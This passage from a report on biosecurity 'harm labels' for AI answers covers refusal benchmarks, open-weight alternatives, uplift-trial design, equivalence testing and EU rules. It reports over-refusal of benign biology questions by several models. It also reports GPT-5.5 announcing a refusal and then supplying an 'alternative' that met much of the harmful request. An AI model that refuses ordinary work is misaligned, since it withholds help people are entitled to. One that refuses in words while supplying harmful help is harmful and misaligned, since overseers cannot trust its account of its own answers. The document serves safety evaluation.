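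Open-weight models are another alternative, and they refuse much less than the most cautious closed models. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts, which general users shouldn't get answers to. Refusal rates ran from 5.6% to 96.4%, and no open-weight model refused even half of the prompts. Marshall and colleagues also tested four closed models again on July 2:

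| Model | Refused in first test | Refused in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B (most cautious open-weight model) | 47.1% | – |

Claude Opus 4.8 held steady, but the other three closed models changed a lot in a few weeks, and not all in the same direction. A developer who relaxed a label in May because Gemini would answer the prompt anyway might have lost that justification by July. By contrast, an open-weight model that people have already downloaded does not change.

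Open models are also not far behind in ability. Marshall and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed models by four months in general capability. The gap in biology may be wider or narrower.

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like plant compound removes human cells from clinical samples, a harmless and routine question in diagnostic research. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, for between 4 and 99 cents each. Quick, an expert in the method, graded their answers between 60% and 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%. The test had one question and one grader, but it shows that an open model can match a leading closed one on specialized material.

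Sometimes the alternative to a model is another model from the same developer. According to R&D World, Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general users, passes flagged life-science queries to Opus 5. A user blocked from the newest model by a label then still has the older model as well as the internet. The label withholds the difference between the two models' answers, which may be small for a textbook question and large for a difficult one.

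### The argument for relaxing a label

These alternatives suggest an argument for answering prompts that a developer now refuses:

1. A developer should withhold a response only if withholding it prevents harm.
2. People who meet a refusal can get equally good help from another source.
3. They will actually find that source and use it.
4. The source will remain available whatever this developer does.
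5. Refusing also turns away people with legitimate questions.

If all of this is true, refusing prevents almost no harm and has a real cost, so the developer should relax the label.

The claim that equally good help exists is easiest to support for routine biology, as in the clinical samples example, and much harder to support for dangerous requests. BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct, and a model that confidently recommends the wrong DNA fragments can't replace one that recommends the right ones. A developer could settle this by scoring both models' answers with the same rubric. Anthropic similarly argues that testing should determine whether open models in general add risk. Even with a lag of only four months, equally good help may not yet exist for the newest models' latest capabilities, and answers that draw on those capabilities are often the ones most worth withholding.

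*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which users' work might have supported biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern routinely evade its access controls. These users could have switched to open models at any time, so they may have found Claude more useful or more convenient. This is some evidence that the alternatives are not as good, and it is also a reason not to rely on refusals, which had not kept these users out.

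Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most high-risk prompts in BioTIER, answered only 76.3% of the benign ones, while most models answered more than 98%. But a developer should try a more accurate filter before relaxing a label, because a model can refuse more high-risk prompts without refusing many more benign ones. Between the two tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk prompts rose by 28 points, while its answer rate on benign prompts changed by no more than about two. According to R&D World, Anthropic says that its updated safeguards trigger 85% less often on benign elementary biology.

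### Objections and replies

A model that anyone can download helps only those who know about it, can run it and think to ask it. Suppose a free baking model would raise beginners' success rate from 40% to 55% if they don't have the closed model, and from 60% to 66% if they do. If only half of beginners use the free model, the average success rate is 47.5% without the closed model and 63% with it, a ratio of 1.33. If they all use the free model, the ratio is 1.2. A developer that refuses prompts with a ratio above 1.25 would therefore refuse if half of beginners used the free model, but answer if all of them did.

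Open models are becoming easy to use. Constantinides and Quick reached theirs through a commercial service, and their whole comparison cost $4.59. But they are experienced researchers who gave the models tools for finding papers, so a novice might get much less from them. Trials can measure how much novices gain directly by giving the control group access to open models. If half of the group ignores them, the result already reflects that.

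**Each developer can cite the others' models as alternatives.** Two companies might have equally good baking models. Beginners succeed 40% of the time with only the internet and 60% of the time with either model or both. Each company measures what its model adds when the other's is already available, finds 60% in both groups and correctly calculates a ratio of 1. But when both models answer, 60% of beginners succeed, compared with 40% if both refuse, so together the models have a ratio of 1.5.

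One reply is to count only sources that nobody can withdraw, such as open weights already in circulation. This breaks the circle between the two closed models, because neither could count the other. It works less well for future releases. The developer of a new open model could point to closed models that answer today, and closed developers could later point to the open model. Marshall and colleagues instead favor a shared minimum standard. If every leading model refuses a type of request, a user gains nothing by asking another one. They are right that this would solve the problem, but no developer can bring it about alone, and the refusal rates show how far off it is.

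**Several sources together may help more than any one of them.** Suppose a task has two obstacles, and a beginner gets past each one half the time without help and 90% of the time with good advice. An open model gives good advice only on the first obstacle, and a closed model only on the second.

| Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Open model only | 90% × 50% = 45% |
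| Closed model only | 50% × 90% = 45% |
| Both | 90% × 90% = 81% |

Before the open model existed, the closed model raised success from 25% to 45%. Now it raises success from 45% to 81%. The ratio is 1.8 both times, but the closed model now adds 36 successes per 100 people instead of 20. Better alternatives have made its answers more dangerous, so the evidence supports tightening the label rather than relaxing it.

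Marshall and colleagues found little gain from combining models. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, and a group of six answered 388. But these figures only count how many prompts got an answer. Two models can both answer a prompt and get different parts of it right, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of combination in the example.

This objection is the most useful for labeling because it suggests looking at each step of a task separately. If open models already give correct advice on the step that a response covers, the case for relaxing the response's label is fairly strong. If the response covers a step where open models usually fail, their progress on the other steps is a reason to keep the label or make it stricter.

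### Choosing a control condition

The same response can get different labels depending on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The table extends the sourdough example, assuming that both groups use everything the condition allows. The last column shows roughly how many people a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Control condition | Without this model | With it | Risk ratio | Label at a threshold of 1.25 | People per group |
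|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | Withhold | 95 |
| Internet and open-weight models | 55% | 66% | 1.2 | Answer | 305 |
| Everything except this model | 62% | 68% | 1.1 | Answer | 990 |

With AI blocked, the ratio measures what this model adds to a world without other AI. Progress by rivals can't lower it, so developers can't use each other's models as an excuse. Blocking AI is also the closest practical version of Anthropic's 2023 baseline. But it can justify refusing help that anyone can get from a free model, which hurts legitimate users.

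Giving the control group open-weight models produces a better estimate of what one developer's refusal prevents, because people will still have those models whatever the developer decides. This is the most sensible control for an individual label, as long as the researchers use current open models and let participants choose how to use them.

The broadest control allows everything except this model, so it measures the developer's own contribution most exactly. But it also introduces the circular reasoning between developers, and what the closed models in it refuse can change within weeks. It is useful for estimating what one company can achieve alone, but a poor basis for deciding what all companies should do.

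A developer could record the result for more than one control. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of Anthropic's August 2026 report covering both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. A label could similarly include one ratio against the internet without AI and another against the internet with open models. If only the first ratio is above the threshold, the case for refusing depends on other developers refusing too.

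The broader controls are also much harder to test. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77 people in each group, fewer than the easiest comparison in the table would need. A trial of that size with open models in the control group would probably find no significant difference, even if the closed model raised success from 55% to 66%. A developer who relaxed the label because of that result would be letting the model answer because the trial was too small.

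## Deciding when to test again and relabel

A label depends on a particular model, grader and set of alternatives, and all of these change. No developer could afford to test everything again after each release, so developers have to decide which labels to recheck, how often, and what result would change them.

### How quickly findings about models go out of date

The retest by Queen and Zou gives a rough idea of how quickly published effects fade. By September 30, 2026, 44% of the 50 effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes coverage in *Nature*, reports that effects lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. Models stopped overcomplicating simple math problems about six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while one social bias lasted more than three years.

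The share of harm labels that are wrong after a year or two may differ from 44%. Widely cited claims often concern conspicuous mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, which developers have good reason to fix. They have no such reason to fix a model's mistakes in dangerous procedures, so those mistakes may last longer, although models' general improvement in biology can remove them anyway. Many labels, such as an expert's label on a fixed text, also don't depend on any claim about a model.

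Model behavior and real-world outcomes can also change in different directions. Recent models rarely invent references, but according to UA.News, the medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz warns that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Harm labels describe what people end up able to do, so retesting the newest model isn't enough to determine them.

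*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes a model's age from how well the evidence still supports a claim (the claim's currency). Iacono audited 40 AI studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study came out, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. He chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

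In Iacono's scheme, claims about what a model can do age fastest, while findings about people and institutions often last longer. An uplift trial produces both kinds of finding. The risk ratio depends on the model and can change with the next release, while the steps at which people fail with only the internet depend on the people, the task and their tools. This is another reason to weight a rubric by those failures instead of by the gap between the two groups.

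### The METR trials of software developers

Few uplift studies with human participants have been repeated with a different generation of AI, and the best example comes from software. As Willison describes, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a task on their own. It had 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

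| | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with no effect, but to tell whether the effect changed, we have to compare the two trials directly. On a logarithmic scale, the first result and the result for returning programmers are about 2.3 standard errors apart if we treat them as independent, so the measured effect probably changed.

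It is much harder to say how much of this change came from better tools. METR considers the new data unreliable because more programmers declined to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

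METR thinks the second trial probably understates the speedup. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks people were most likely to hold back.

Surveys aren't a good replacement for new trials, though they cost less. In a May 2026 questionnaire, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. The typical estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The earlier estimate covers a time when METR's own trial was measuring a slowdown, though the trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between estimated and measured effects, gave lower estimates than any other subgroup.

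Biology trials avoid part of the problem. Hong and colleagues set the tasks in their laboratory trial and kept each person in one group throughout, so nobody could hold back a task. But METR warns that assigning people instead of tasks makes selection among people worse. Someone used to working with AI may refuse to join a trial that could mean eight weeks without it. If the people who would gain the most stay away, the trial will underestimate uplift, and labels based on it will be too lenient. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could help here too. Researchers should also report how many people declined or left because they didn't want to work without AI.

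### Why trials can't keep up with releases

Four frontier models appeared during Active Site's $1.9 million laboratory trial. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, writes in a METR post that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Outside testers get little of that time. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, long enough to run benchmarks but not to teach a beginner cell culture.

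Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and running benchmarks on every model released in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so giving recruited participants another model adds little to it. But if everyone in a group can use every model, the trial measures only the models' combined effect. Learning what each model adds would require more groups, and therefore more people.

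Even at this pace, the wait would be long. Suppose trials start every six months, run for two months and take another two to analyze. A model released just after one trial starts would wait ten months for a result from the next. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic released seven models in its Opus line in about 15 months. At that rate, the model would have about four successors before its trial result came out. Righetti mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appear. This would shorten the wait, but fewer people would test each model.

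The proposal applies only where a developer can meaningfully reverse a release. A company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards after a bad trial result. Righetti thinks a somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails when the release can't be undone, the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. Open-weight models are the clearest case of a release that can't be undone, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

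Labels need a stricter version of this condition, because changing a label doesn't undo the answers a model has already given. If a beginner needs weeks of help with failed experiments, tightening the label partway through still prevents most of that help. But if one correct answer completes a design step, tightening the label later can't undo the help. Developers shouldn't relax labels on answers of that kind on the assumption that a later trial will catch any mistake.

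### A procedure for each new version

Between trials, a developer needs a check that fits into the time before a release. A reasonable one has five steps:

1. Give the new model the prompts in the anchor set, a fixed set of expert-labeled items, and score its answers.
2. Replay prompts from old trials, relying mainly on the first prompt on each topic, because later ones depend on the old model's answers.
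3. Recheck the grader on answers from the new model that experts have labeled.
4. Test whether any increase in harmful help is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.
5. Keep, review or withdraw each class of label.

The anchor set makes different versions comparable. It should include prompts that the trial model answered correctly, prompts that it got wrong and harmless prompts close to the boundary. Each prompt should be stored with the trial model's original answers and the experts' labels. A developer should collect those answers early, before the trial model is retired. Participants in the laboratory trial used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired on August 5, 2026, according to AI Central. Outside researchers can no longer get new answers from it. The developer should also collect several answers per prompt, because models vary from run to run. Marshall and colleagues ran each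 BioTIER prompt ten times.

Safeguard settings have to match as well. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but could not draw a clear conclusion because the filters were switched off only for GPT-5.5. A developer should switch the filters off for both versions to measure what the models know, or leave them on for both to measure what users will get.

Refusals can also distort the scores. On a SecureBio test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test, so its accuracy on the rest is weak evidence about the full set. In one protein design task, GPT-5.5 said it was refusing in every run, but then often described an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. The score should therefore depend on what the answer contains, not on whether it begins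 with a refusal.

Anchor set prompts must stay out of the training data, or scores will change only on the anchor set. Developers also have good reasons to add new tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several from OpenAI that he hadn't seen before. In one, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another simulates several weeks of laboratory work, but OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift. Tests like these may reveal abilities that an old anchor set can't, but they have no earlier scores for comparison. A developer should therefore also run them on older models where it still can, and keep using the anchor set.

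### Rechecking the grader

The results from an AI checker can change over time, as can those from the model being tested. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that check citations, tested two Anthropic models in May and again in September with the same model identifiers, prompt, temperature and random seed. The two models were 0.3 percentage points apart both times, but the leader had changed. This shows that a fixed name and fixed settings don't guarantee the same scores, and that developers shouldn't act on very small differences. The gap is too small to show that either model had become a bad checker.

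A developer that replaces its grader should rescore the stored answers with the new one. Suppose the old grader found usable help in 20% of the trial model's answers, and the new grader finds it in 23% of those same answers and 24% of a newer model's. Three points of the four-point increase then come from the change of grader, and only one comes from the model.

Experts still need to label a fresh sample of the new model's answers, because the grader's error rates on old answers may not carry over.

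### Testing against a margin

If an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between two models, the models may be alike, or the test may have been too small. In an equivalence test, the developer chooses a margin, the largest change it would accept, and assumes the models differ by more than that unless the data rule it out.

For harm labels, the main concern is an increase in harmful help, so a one-sided version is enough:

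*d* + 1.645 × *SE* < Δ

Here *d* is the new model's rate of harmful help minus the old model's, *SE* is the standard error of that difference, and Δ is the margin. The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the true increase equals the margin, the new model has about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose again that sourdough were something to keep from beginners, and that an anchor set has 400 prompts about it. The old model gives usable help on 80 of them (20%) and the new one on 88 (22%). The margin is 5 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error is 2.9 points and the upper limit on the increase is 6.7 points, so the new model fails. The difference would not be significant in an ordinary test.

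But both models answered the same 400 prompts, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the new model gives usable help on 20 prompts where the old one didn't, and doesn't give it on 12 where the old one did. The standard error falls to 1.4 points and the upper limit to 4.3, so the new model passes.

The developer should still review the labels on those 20 prompts, because an average doesn't show which ones changed. If 15 of the 20 are among 40 prompts about judging when dough has risen, that topic has become much more dangerous even though the whole set passed. Each topic needs its own test. If about 8% of prompts flip in one direction or the other with no net change, a topic needs about 200 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, or about 1,240 with a 2-point margin.

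The margin should reflect how much a change would affect people. In the sourdough trial, the pass rate at the rising step was 56% without a model and 77% with one. If good advice explains the whole gap, giving it to everyone would raise overall success from 40% to about 55%. Giving it to an extra 5% of beginners would add about 0.7 successes per 100 beginners. The real figure could be higher, because someone who gets a useless answer can ask again.

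Running the equivalence test on people would take far more effort. If 40% of beginners succeed with either model and the margin is 10 points, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the laboratory trial had. Most comparisons between versions will therefore have to rely on answers to prompts, with occasional trials to check whether those answers still predict what people can do.

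### Keeping, reviewing or withdrawing labels

The test has three possible outcomes. The whole confidence interval may fall below the margin, include it or lie above it. What a developer should do depends on the type of label:

| Class of label | Below the margin | Includes the margin | Above the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label on a stored response | Keep | Keep | Keep, unless users have new tools |
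| Prompt label: answer | Keep, but review prompts that changed | Review, starting with the most severe topics | Withdraw |
| Prompt label: refuse | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Label copied from a similar prompt | Keep if the original label stands | Review with the original | Withdraw with the original |
| Rule that answers on a topic are harmless | Keep for this version only | Withdraw | Withdraw |

Labels that a grader assigned are also conditional on the grader passing its own recheck. If it fails, none of the results in the table can be trusted until the developer corrects or replaces the grader.

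"Refuse" labels need a separate test for over-refusal, since evidence that a model gives more harmful help is no reason to relax them. This test is less urgent for preventing misuse, but never running it would leave legitimate users with restrictions that no longer have a purpose.

When a developer withdraws a label, it must decide how the model should respond until there is a new one. For a topic with catastrophic potential, the sensible default is to refuse or answer only in general terms. For ordinary biology, the model could keep answering while experts review the prompts. The developer should choose these defaults before it sees any results, because the pressure to keep a new model permissive will be strongest just before release. Righetti similarly argues in his METR post that safeguards can take months to build, so developers should have them ready before a trial shows that they need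 them.

### How small changes add up

Each model in a series can pass a comparison with its predecessor while small changes add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this biocreep. A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than the standard treatment, and the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial. After several rounds, the latest drug may be much worse than the original, even though each drug was within the allowed margin of the one before it.

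With harm labels, "worse" means that a model gives more harmful help. If each version may be 10% worse than the last, the largest possible increase after *n* versions is 1.1 to the power of *n*. Starting from usable help on 20% of prompts, the worst case is:

| New version | Prompts with usable help | Increase over the trial model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 21% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 33% |
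| 4 | 29.3% | 46% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 61% |

At the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases, five versions would take about a year. The 61% is an upper limit, reached only if every version used its full allowance. But AI models may be more prone to drift than drugs are, because developers are trying to make each version more capable, so the changes will tend to go in the same direction instead of canceling out.

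The remedy is a second test against the original trial model, with its own limit. If that limit is a 25% total increase, the third version in the table fails even though it is only 10% worse than the second. The trial model is the right baseline because researchers have measured its effect on people, while later versions are connected to that measurement only through scores on prompts.

Developers do compare new models with recent ones. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's biological risk effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6's. Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. Even if both judgments are right, a reader could still be unsure how far Opus 4.8 is from the models in the laboratory trial. Anthropic also compared Opus 4.8 with a fixed threshold for helping experts develop novel weapons and found that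 the model didn't cross it, so this uncertainty isn't evidence that Anthropic missed any drift.

Failing the cumulative test is a good reason to run another trial, or at least a short experiment on the step where the scores changed most. If people do no better with the newer answers, the developer can restore the old labels with better evidence than before.

### What current rules require

The most detailed public rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Before releasing one, a developer that has signed the code must complete a full risk assessment, though it may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The developer also runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain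 amount of time or training compute.

A developer can skip some of the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out the conditions. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three tests:

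- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

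These conditions resemble an equivalence test, but the code gives no number for a negligible margin or a minor increase. It does offer some protection against cumulative drift, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one, unless it was on the market before the chapter came out. That exception is a weakness, because a model from before July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment. A new frontier model will usually score higher than any model from that time, so the exemption is mainly useful for smaller or less capable releases.

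The code also lists grounds for updating the report on a model. It doesn't mention labels on prompts or responses, but each ground suggests which labels to recheck:

| Ground for updating the report | Labels to recheck |
|---|---|
| More training, new tools or more computing power per answer | Labels that assume the model will get something wrong |
| Changes in how people use the model or the software around it | "Safe" labels on partial answers |
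| A serious incident or near miss, including with a similar model | All labels on the topic involved |
| Evidence that earlier evaluations no longer apply to real conditions | All labels that depend on the trial in question |

If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed, will soon have a more capable successor or qualify as similarly safe. It must review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for evaluations in most cases, which is far longer than SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 but much shorter than the laboratory trial.

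Developers' frameworks also set rules for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. A limited search did not find what triggers re-evaluation in the latest versions of these documents, so it is unclear how their triggers compare with the EU code's.

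### Refusals that change after release

A new version isn't the only reason to test again. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers, starting on October 6, 2026. Most models were stable, but two changed noticeably within a month:

| Model | Measure | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
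| Claude Opus 5.5 | Benign prompts answered | 37.3% (October 29) | 56.7% (November 5) |
| Grok 4.7 | High-risk prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |

After one week, Claude Opus 5.5 was answering about 28 more of the 144 benign prompts than before and still refusing nearly all of the high-risk ones. Grok 4.7 was answering about 34 more of the 398 high-risk prompts than before, but only slightly more of the benign ones.

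SecureBio traced both changes to blocks by the service around the model. This fits Anthropic's statement in November that it was continuing to reduce false alarms from its safety classifiers. Service blocks had also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate earlier in the year. When that rate jumped, the share of refusals that came from the service instead of the model went from zero to almost 100%, according to Marshall and colleagues.

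A change like this doesn't make a label wrong, because the label records what the model should do, while the repeated run measures what users actually get. The service moved closer to BioTIER's labels for Opus 5.5 and away from them for Grok 4.7. A developer that saw only the refusal rate might relabel prompts when it should be adjusting a filter.

These runs are cheap enough to repeat every week or month, so they should happen at regular intervals as well as when models are released. They can't replace the anchor set, because BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct. They are also a reason to store the date and filter settings with every replay, since a newer model may appear to give no harmful help on a topic only because a filter blocked its answers that week.

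### A sample label record

Developers can run these checks only if they know what each label depends on. Iacono recommends that every study report a set of "Model Facts", including the exact model version, how researchers accessed it, the dates, the system prompt, the tools and any model used as a judge. Only 7 of the 40 studies he audited gave a precise identifier such as a dated version. Labels need the same details, plus the trial and rubric they are based on. Developers should also keep old records. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU code requires them to retain detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years.

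The most useful field may be one that states whether the label depends on the model making mistakes. When a new version comes out, the developer can search for the labels that do and check them first. The confidence entry should name the model it applies to, since a developer can be sure of a label for the trial model and know almost nothing about its successor. The review date prompts a check for changes that happen without a model release, such as better search engines or a new tool.

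This record is for a harmless prompt from the sourdough example. The trial model could give good written advice about rising times but couldn't judge dough from a photograph:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Has the dough in this photo risen enough?" |
| Label | Answer |
| Reason | The trial model judged 21 of 40 test photos correctly, about as well as guessing |
| Depends on the model making mistakes | Yes |
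| Trial model | Model A, version of May 1, 2025, with safety filters off |
| Control condition | Internet without AI |
| People and task | 100 beginners baking a first loaf |
| Trial result | Risk ratio 1.5 for all use of the model (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.3), with no separate result for photos |
| Threshold | Withhold if there is at least a one-in-four chance that the ratio for this kind of help exceeds 1.25 |
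| Source of the label | Two experts, not copied from another prompt |
| Rubric version | 1.2, criterion for ending the rise at the right time |
| Grader version | Grader B, version of June 10, 2025, with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity on expert-labeled answers |
| Confidence | High for Model A, low for any later version |
| Default if withdrawn | General advice only, without judging the photo |
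| Review date | March 1, 2027, or before the next model version, whichever comes first |
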